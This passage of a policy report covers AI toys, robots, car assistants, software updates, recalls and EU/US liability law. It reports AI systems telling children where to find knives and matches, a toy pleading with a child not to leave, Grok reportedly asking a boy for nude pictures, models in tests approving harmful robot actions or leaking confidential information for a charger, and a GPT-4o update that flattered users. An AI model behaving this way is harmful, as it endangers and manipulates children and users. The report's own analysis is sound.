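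This evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison, because the researchers could not establish exactly which models the other toys used. Miko 3 also kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next in its ordinary mode, which makes it a duller companion but leaves a conversation little room to drift. GPT-4o was also part of the problem, because a model that stayed within its limits for an hour would have made up for FoloToy's weak filters.

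The tests can't show how often a child would get such answers, because the toys answered the same question differently at different times and the researchers present their transcripts as a sample. The researchers raised the sexual topics themselves and concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, though it is much easier to imagine a child asking where the matches are.

Some of the faults had little to do with the language model. Miko 3's speech recognition sometimes misheard the robot's name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players of 17 and over, and the robot then talked about the game. When a researcher said goodbye, the robot sometimes answered that it would be sad. It also rewarded daily use with "gems" and suggested content that needed a paid subscription. These features are the manufacturer's design choices, and a better model would not remove them.

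### Withdrawal and return

The test results came out on 13 November 2025. Within a week, FoloToy withdrew Kumma and its other AI toys and started an internal safety audit, according to CP24 (2025). OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models for policy violations, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

FoloToy acted voluntarily, and OpenAI enforced contract terms that require firms building on its models to keep minors safe. No regulator seems to have ordered either step. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission handles toy hazards such as lead, magnets and small batteries, and Murray and colleagues note that virtually all recalls are voluntary because the agency cannot automatically order one. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots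 may affect children. The same month, it acted against Apitor, a maker of toy robots, over the collection of children's location data.

OpenAI could cut off the toymaker within days, without having to prove a hazard. But a toy that can switch between developers' models does not depend on any one of them. Kumma was soon back on sale, and Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy had changed it after the audit. AFP found from FoloToy's website that the relaunched bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI then apparently gave FoloToy access again. The bear thus seems to have used several models within a short time, and a parent looking at it in a shop could not have known which one it had.

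OpenAI told the researchers that no one under 13 may use its models, yet it let toy companies build them into products for much younger children. It offers those companies tools for detecting harmful content, but it was unclear whether the companies had to use them. In the EU, a toymaker could claim the developer's help under Article 25 of the AI Act only if its toy counted as high-risk.

### Tests in 2026

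The nonprofit Common Sense Media also tested AI toys and found in January 2026 that more than a quarter of their responses were unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). It advised against the toys for children under five and urged "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 13 (Klein, 2026, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*).

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. The table compares four toys across the two years, using results from Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

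| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Explicit in long conversations; gave places to find knives and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 | Mostly deflected; sometimes discouraged the user from leaving | Protested less at goodbyes; owners can turn the chatbot off |
| Curio's Grok | Refused most questions | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
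| Alilo's AI bunny | Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit again; gave places to find bleach and knives |

Kumma's improvement shows that a manufacturer can fix much of this problem, but FoloToy had changed both the model and its safeguards by then, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Alilo promised a rigorous review in December 2025, but its bunny, which it markets for children as young as three, later failed again.

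Another toy, a $120 panda from GoLabs, gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Its filters, like the bunny's, weakened as conversations went on. The Ropet robotic pet has a software fault that does not depend on which model it uses. It took photographs of a researcher while its "Minor Mode" was on, although Ropet claims this mode prevents new photos.

NBC News also tested toys in November 2026. A plush cat that Contixo advertised for "safe roleplay" from the age of three described massacres and sexual violence in detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it online, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026). Other toys in the test switched to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple".

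Developers have replaced GPT-4o and the 2025 version of Mistral Large with much stronger models, so the Kumma transcripts are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. But toys on sale a year later failed in the same ways. Either their makers were still using older or cheaper models, or better models did not make up for poor integration. Outsiders can't tell which, because toymakers often don't disclose the model.

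### Retailers, state bans and EU toy law

On 23 November 2026 more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show the toys are safe. Amazon then removed toys made by at least eight brands and said that sellers of AI toys need prior approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Giella reports that eBay had not taken similar steps by early December.

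Amazon's check takes place before sale, when no US regulator reviews a toy's conversation. The check is private, and campaigners complain that nobody outside the company knows how the approval will work. The removals included Miko and Curio, whose toys had been among the more careful in PIRG's 2025 tests.

Two states have passed temporary bans:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
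| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Duration | Four years | Five years |
| Toys for | Children under 16 | Children 12 and under |

New York's law covers the manufacture, distribution and sale of AI-enabled children's toys, with civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The law came too late for the 2026 holiday season. A Pennsylvania bill proposes a three-year ban.

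California's law uses an existing definition of a companion chatbot, according to *SB 867* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June. The chatbot must give human-like responses, be capable of meeting a user's social needs, and be able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A toy that forgets everything between prompts, as Miko 3 mostly did in 2025, might therefore fall outside the ban, although its maker sells it as a companion. The June text also let injured people sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

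The same text defined a toy by the use its manufacturer designed or intended, which leaves the same loophole as in medical device law. Many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as three but had an age setting of 16 to 18, according to Daily Voice. If courts accepted that setting as the manufacturer's intention, those toys could escape a ban that stops at 16. A court would probably also look at the advertising, and it is hard to believe that a plush bunny is intended for adults.

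A ban on the whole product means the state doesn't have to decide whether the model or the integration was at fault. It also blocks products from makers who have solved the problem, and it doesn't stop a child from using a chatbot on a parent's phone. In October, New York separately banned certain unsafe chatbot features for children, such as those that foster emotional dependency.

The EU has chosen assessment instead of a ban. Its new toy law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, replaces a 2009 directive and applies from 1 August 2030. It expressly includes children's mental health in toy safety, so the maker of a talking bear will have to assess how conversations with it might affect a child, as well as physical hazards such as loose eyes. The assessment would cover explicit answers and probably the bear's pleas for the child not to leave. The regulation doesn't set a test for either, so much will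 depend on the standards.

Until then the 2009 directive applies. Its general duty not to endanger a child's health might let an authority act against a toy bear that explains how to light matches, but most of its detailed rules concern materials and construction. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to qualifying toys from August 2028. One of the Act's bans already covers AI that exploits children's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban fits a toy that urges a child to do something dangerous better than one that answers a question about knives.

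### Language models in charge of robots

Most of the evidence on robots comes from experiments, some of which involved no robot, rather than from products on sale. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models in text whether a robot should carry out various tasks, and how it should treat people described by characteristics such as disability, religion or nationality. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm. Most accepted a robot taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife.

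The fault lies in the models, since the test involved nothing else. But the models, which include GPT-3.5, date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since replaced them. The test also can't show what a finished robot would do. For example, a vacuum cleaner has no arm to take a crutch, and a manufacturer could restrict a stronger robot to a fixed list of actions.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested software agents in a simulated home on 750 tasks, many of them hazardous. Even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. The agents differed a lot in how well they completed tasks, but changing an agent's design or the model behind it did little to increase refusals. This suggests that the models of the time shared a weakness that integrating them into agents did not fix by itself.

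In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got better results by giving models written rules. They built their test cases partly from hospital injury reports. With the best set of automatically generated rules, a model's judgements matched people's in 84.3% of cases, more than with no rules or with rules that people wrote. The model still disagreed with people in about one case in six, which is a high rate for a machine that can hurt somebody.

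Real hardware adds problems unrelated to moral judgment. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and help deliver butter. The model received camera images and gave high-level commands, such as driving to a position, while ordinary software handled the motors. The tasks included finding the right package, noticing that the person had moved, and waiting until they had taken the butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks. People who steered the robot through the same interface averaged 95%, which is good evidence that the models, rather than the robot or the interface, limited performance. A Google model trained specifically for robots scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

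Andon Labs also tested whether the robot, when its battery was low, would share confidential information in exchange for a working charger. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a blurry picture of a laptop screen. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but disclosed where the laptop was. These were single demonstrations, and the blur suggests that Claude may not have recognised the screen as confidential.

All these models have successors that are far better at long tasks, so the 40% is a poor guide to what a robot could do in late 2026. The comparison with people will stay useful for longer, because a manufacturer can repeat it with any new model before putting it into a product. Researchers have also shown that attackers can talk language models into harmful robot actions, so good results in ordinary tests are not enough.

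### Assistants in cars

Carmakers began with limited integrations. When Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024, the car's own system kept control of functions such as heating and navigation. It sent ChatGPT only the questions it couldn't answer, and Volkswagen said ChatGPT had no access to vehicle data. Tesla added xAI's Grok in July 2025 and said Grok did not issue commands to the car. In December 2025, Tesla let Grok set and change navigation destinations.

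A wrong answer from an assistant like these can mislead or upset people in the car, but it can't steer the car. In the best-known complaint, Farah Nasser, a Canadian journalist, told the broadcaster CBC in October 2025 that Grok had asked her 12-year-old son to send nude pictures during a conversation about football in the family's Tesla.

This could have come from the model, from the instructions behind the personality in use, or from the lack of an effective check on who was in the car. Outsiders would need the exact settings and xAI's server logs to tell these causes apart. Investigators have some reason to suspect the instructions, because xAI had blamed a code change, not the underlying model, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X that July, though that was the company's own account of a different incident. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer that sells a family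 car can foresee a child in the back seat, just as a toymaker can foresee a child asking about matches.

A voice assistant can distract drivers even when all its answers are correct. In a 2015 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer and colleagues found that drivers could remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after using voice commands. Those systems were clumsy and often misheard people, so a fluent assistant may require less effort per request, but it may also lead to much longer conversations. Crash reports are unlikely to show which effect is larger, since they seldom record what a driver was discussing with the car.

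## Updates, incident reports and recalls

FoloToy could put a different company's model into its teddy bear without asking any regulator. Makers of medical devices and cars have less freedom, because the FDA, a notified body or an approval authority examined one version of the product, and the evidence for that version may not hold for the next. This is a bigger problem with learned models than with ordinary software, because retraining can change a model's answers in any case, including those the engineers did not mean to change.

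### Changes agreed before sale

A US device maker that wants to change its software significantly normally has to make a new submission to the FDA and wait for the result. Since December 2022, federal law has also let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA reviews the two together, and the maker can then make the planned changes without another submission. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan doesn't allow autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

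IMVARIA's Fibresolve is one of the few published examples. The software analyses CT scans of the lungs to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that even experts find hard to tell from some 200 other lung conditions. The FDA authorised it in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe how the company, which employs some of the authors, updated it under a plan:

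1. The plan fixed the types of change and the test in advance. A new version could not be worse than the original by 10 percentage points or more, either at finding the disease or at correctly clearing patients without it.
2. IMVARIA made one change. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on version 1 if these are missing.
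3. The company trained the new network on patients who were not in the test group.
4. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the disease when present | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Cleared patients without it | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

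Version 2 passed because the bottom of each interval is well above −10. It found 37 of the 83 patients instead of 34, which is too small a gain to show that it is better. The margin is generous, since a drop of 10 points from 41% would mean missing a quarter of the patients whom version 1 found. Comparing version 2 with the originally authorised version usefully stops small losses from adding up over several updates. Reusing the same 300 patients is a weakness, because the company knew how version 1 had done on them before it designed version 2, and a good result will mean less each time it tests another version on them.

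It is unclear when the FDA first approved the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the approval came with the 2024 authorisation, while the FDA (2025) lists an authorised plan under a 510(k) clearance of 7 November 2025. Both could be right if the 2025 clearance covered a revised plan.

Few makers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. The researchers could not identify the barriers. One may be that a maker has to know its next changes in advance, which is especially hard if another firm develops the model.

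### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act has a similar mechanism, which requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned at the original assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

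The main difference from the US system is that the FDA always reviews the plan, while under the AI Act a provider that assesses its own system also approves its own plan. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could plan to retrain it every month, and nobody outside the firm would have to judge whether the plan's limits on those changes were strict enough unless an authority later asked.

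The concept of substantial modification also affects the Act's grace period for designs already on sale, which ends once the maker significantly changes the design. The Act's original preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a system from before the start date has never had an AI Act assessment in which its provider could have planned changes, so it's unclear whether the exemption for planned changes applies to it.

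This gives makers an incentive to put off improvements. Suppose a company finds that the AI in its lifts often fails to detect children. Retraining the AI might bring every new lift of that model under the full requirements, while leaving the fault alone would not. General product law still obliges the company to fix a dangerous lift, but the company might well delay a useful improvement that safety doesn't require.

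The European Union tied the grace period to the first unit sold. This works for lifts but works badly for a remote service that has one running copy and changes every fortnight, because it is hard to say when an updated service stops being the same "type and model".

### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A carmaker must have a software update management system, meaning procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. An approval authority certifies this system for up to three years. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must work out whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker must first get an extension of the approval or a new one. Inspectors can read an identification number from the car that shows which approved software is installed.

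For over-the-air updates, the regulation also requires the maker to tell the user what the update is for and to make sure the car has enough power to finish it. If the update fails, the car must return to its previous version or go into a safe state. If installing an update while driving would be unsafe, the maker must ensure that the car cannot be driven during installation.

None of this tests whether a retrained network drives better. The authority that approved the driving system has to judge that. Retraining can change how the car behaves on any road, so the maker would probably need an extension of the approval nearly every time, which gives carmakers a reason to group their changes into a few large releases. These rules have mostly not applied to voice assistants that get their answers from a remote server.

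In the US, carmakers don't need government approval before selling a model, so they have no approval to extend when they update its software. A maker can update every car overnight if the cars still meet the federal equipment standards. If the update fixes a safety defect, the law treats it as a recall even though no car goes to a garage, and the maker has to file a report with NHTSA.

### Model versions on a developer's server

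Developers that sell access through an API usually offer dated versions of a model as well as a general name that always refers to the latest version. A manufacturer that chooses a dated version avoids planned changes until the developer retires that version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, less than seven weeks after releasing it there, and removed it three months later.

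These periods are short for a regulated product. The FDA took 130 days to clear Fibresolve's 2025 submission, so a device maker that needed a new clearance for a replacement model could lose the old model before the new one was cleared, even without counting the time for its own tests. A change control plan would help only if it covered the replacement.

A dated model version can also start behaving differently by accident. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, although the models had not changed. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. By the company's account, this affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Anthropic's tests did not catch the problem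 quickly, and user complaints were confusing because the faults affected different servers at different times.

A manufacturer that repeats its own tests can easily miss infrequent faults. If a random 0.8% of requests return faulty answers, a daily test of 100 scans has about a 45% chance of finding none (0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45).

Planned changes between versions can be much larger. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The second result is weak evidence about the model's programming ability, but a product that ran the code automatically would have stopped working. Those versions are no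 longer in use, but the formatting problem is still relevant to manufacturers, because a model can improve by most measures and still break a product that depends on its earlier behavior.

### Who has to report incidents

Reporting duties differ in what triggers them as well as in speed. The table gives the main ones.

| Field | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving and driver assistance, US | Maker or operator to NHTSA | Crash with the system on in the last 30 seconds | 5 days if the crash is serious; monthly for minor crashes of automated vehicles |
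| Medical devices, US | Maker to the FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
| Medical devices, EU | Maker to a national authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| High-risk AI, EU | Provider to a national authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights law, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
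| Models with systemic risk, EU | Developer to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Frontier models, California | Developer to the state's emergency services office | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The EU duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI does not bind anyone in practice yet. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone the duty itself, which is in Article 73, but they postponed the high-risk classification rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

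Some events will fall under two regimes. Suppose the device maker's scan reader, which uses a general-purpose model, misses a collapsed lung and the patient dies. The maker has 10 days to tell the device authority. It usually won't have to file a second report under the AI Act, which limits reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights law. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer may also have to report to the AI Office, which supervises the model, but may not know about the death. Device law requires the maker to inform the authority but not the developer, so the AI Office could easily hear nothing.

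Other events fall under no regime. If the furniture retailer's assistant wrongly tells a visitor that an X-ray looks normal, neither the retailer nor the software firm has to report the error, because the assistant is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. Only the model developer might have to report it, and only if its model is above the threshold and somebody tells the developer about the error.

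The reporting rules also leave a gap for models in testing. The code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release, so a developer could argue that it need not report a break-in by an unreleased model.

The US crash order also has a gap because it applies only after a collision. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), the order required a report within five days. When Waymo's cars later drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone, it required no report. Near misses like these are probably the best early warning of a deadly crash.

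### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns its robotaxis and controls their software, so recalls should be about as easy for it as they could be for any vehicle company. It can restrict where the cars drive within a day and update all of them within weeks. Its record since late 2025 suggests that making a fix that works is harder than distributing one.

| Recall | Defect | Waymo's first remedy | Afterwards |
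|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars set off again before a school bus had finished its stop | Software update | Most reported violations came after the update |
| May 2026 | Cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps | NHTSA was still waiting for a final remedy when it replied |
| June 2026 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Software update | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
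| November 2026 | Cars drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving | No final remedy by the end of the month |
| November 2026 | Cars responded badly to police directing traffic by hand | Software update | Too early to judge |

Waymo's construction-zone recall shows the process in most detail. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its operations and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It updated all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, before the update was complete.

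Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered a coned-off section three days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, before the change. The date determines whether the change had already failed. The recall filing's date of 9 November seems more likely for that event, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week.

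On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits after finding that its driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). The freeway ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. Before the pause, its cars used freeways in five operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

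Waymo filed the two newest recalls on 19 November. The one for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those events.

Because Waymo needs a state permit, California could order it to prove that its fix works before its cars return to the freeway, a power that the federal recall system mostly lacks. In a recall, the company usually decides the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy, and NHTSA can question the remedy afterwards. On 9 November the agency opened such a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the school-bus fix, about a year after the company said it had finished the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). It opened another in 2024 after Tesla updated more than two million cars to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot.

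The freeway ban could move passengers into more dangerous cars, because Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, by the company's own figures. That would be a strong argument against banning the service altogether. It is weaker against a ban limited to freeways, because an average over all roads is poor evidence of the risk to road workers standing behind cones, and Waymo had already tried to fix this problem several times.

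### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA also uses "recall" for corrections that leave a device where it is. In December 2024 Philips issued one for software that monitors heart patients at home. For two years, from July 2022 to July 2024, the software had failed to send some high-risk heart recordings to the technicians who should have reviewed them. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification and linked the fault to two deaths and 109 injuries. Philips could correct the software without collecting any monitors.

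Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), looked at 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (about 6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and recalls were associated with a lack of clinical validation.

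These figures don't show that better trials would have prevented the recalls. Large listed companies accounted for most of the recalls. They have more devices in use and more staff to look for faults, so a recall can be a sign of careful monitoring. The study also counted recalls of whole devices, including scanners and laboratory machines, and the learned software may not have been at fault in many of these.

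Recalls probably miss the most typical AI failures. AI that reads scans might become slightly less accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner, without causing any single event that a doctor would think to report. Adverse event reports have a similar weakness. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports to the FDA linked to 823 cleared AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. The other devices probably had more problems than were reported.

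### Withdrawing a model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, sometimes encouraging bad decisions. Three days later OpenAI started to restore the previous version. It had no specific test for flattery. It then acknowledged that it had released the update because other tests looked good, even though some of its expert testers had noticed something odd.

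OpenAI did not have to file anything with any authority. The public knows about the fault only from users and from OpenAI's explanation. Waymo, by contrast, had to state in a public filing how many vehicles were affected, when its committees met and what the fix would do. An AI developer also decides for itself whether a change in behaviour is a fault. No authority can investigate whether the repair worked unless another law applies, such as the EU's rules on models with systemic risk.

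Quick changes to a model can cause problems for firms that depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days. A hospital could not wait that long for its scan reader. If the developer switched off a faulty version overnight, the device maker would have to either use an untested replacement or leave doctors to read every scan unaided until the replacement had been tested.

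## Who pays for harm

Updates and recalls protect other people from a faulty product, but they don't compensate anyone it has already injured. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that a company was careless. In a product liability claim, they only have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, even if the maker was careful. This rule, called strict liability, favours the injured person, but it applies only to products, and legislators and judges developed it for physical goods.

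If the braking software in a forklift fails, the forklift is defective whether the software counts as a product or a service. The classification matters when a firm supplies software alone, as with a chatbot, or when the injured person wants to sue the supplier of the forklift's software. The EU has settled most of this by legislation, while American courts are still deciding it case by case.

### Software as a product in EU law

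The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so two identical forklifts sold a month apart can fall under different laws. The date is harder to apply to a chatbot that has been online for years, which probably comes under the new rules only when its developer changes it substantially.

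The new definition of a product includes software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that, under the directive's preamble, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Germany's new law treats software as a product however a firm supplies it. Software that reads medical scans is therefore a product whether it runs on the hospital's own computer or on a remote server.

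The preamble mentions AI systems but not the models inside them, so a developer could argue that a model on its own is not an AI system. This probably makes little difference for a forklift, because the directive's definition of a component also includes any digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A detector that depends on the developer's server fits that description.

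Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a child traumatised by a talking toy could have a claim. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by ranking software has no claim under it.

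A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive could therefore apply more widely than medical device law. Device law doesn't cover the furniture retailer's assistant when a visitor shows it an X-ray, but a court hearing the visitor's injury claim could still ask whether the software firm should have foreseen that use.

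Someone harmed by a chatbot's answer would face an obstacle in EU product liability law, which distinguishes a product from the information in it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper is not a defective product merely because it prints wrong health advice. A reader had followed a tip to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The preamble to the new Product Liability Directive also excludes information from the definition of a product. A chatbot's answer is information, but software generates it, and a flaw in that software may be why the answer is wrong, so courts could decide either way. Treating a wrong answer as a software defect seems better, because the mistake comes from the product itself rather than from a human writer, as it does in a newspaper.

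### Who is liable, and for how long

The maker of a finished product is liable for every component it built in, and for components that others connect or update with its consent. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either maker. The directive forbids both from limiting their liability to the injured person through their terms and conditions.

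If a maker is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the maker's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most AI model developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The liability directive's definition of a representative doesn't depend on which law the appointment was made under, so a representative that agreed only to keep documents for the AI Office could arguably face injury claims.

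A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service or a missing safety update, and the cause was within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A product isn't defective only because a better version exists. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the responsible firm. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

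Makers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The maker has to prove that scientific and technical knowledge in general, not just its own, was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, either at the time of sale or while the product stayed under its control. This will probably be of limited help to AI makers, because engineers already know that image models sometimes miss people. A maker would have to argue that nobody could have discovered a particular weakness, such as failing to detect people in a new kind of reflective clothing. States may drop the defence in some circumstances. Finland will continue to exclude it, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

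Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer's detection model would qualify, but a model that a large company gives away to attract cloud customers might not, because under the directive a firm can supply something commercially without charging for it. The exemption doesn't extend to manufacturers, so a forklift maker that builds in the volunteer's model is liable for the truck and probably can't recover the compensation it pays from anyone.

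### Disclosure and presumptions

An injured person rarely has the records that would show why a neural network failed. The directive leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but makes it lighter. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts must protect trade secrets in the process, and they can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it consists of several million log entries.

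The court must presume that a product is defective in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive because it mostly forbids states from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

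The presumption about safety requirements makes product regulation more useful to victims. If a boiler maker breaches the AI Act's accuracy requirement after August 2028 and the combustion control then causes a fire, the injured householder may not have to prove a defect. Complying gives the maker no equivalent protection unless obeying the law made the product defective.

### Late national laws and the withdrawn AI proposal

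A directive works through national laws, and most states have been slow to pass them. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, so at least four states will be ready on 9 December, and others may have finished during the autumn. If a state is late, an injured person can't rely on the directive itself against a company, but the courts have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

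In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output. This would have helped the rejected job applicant, whom the product directive does not cover. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal was also part of its drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

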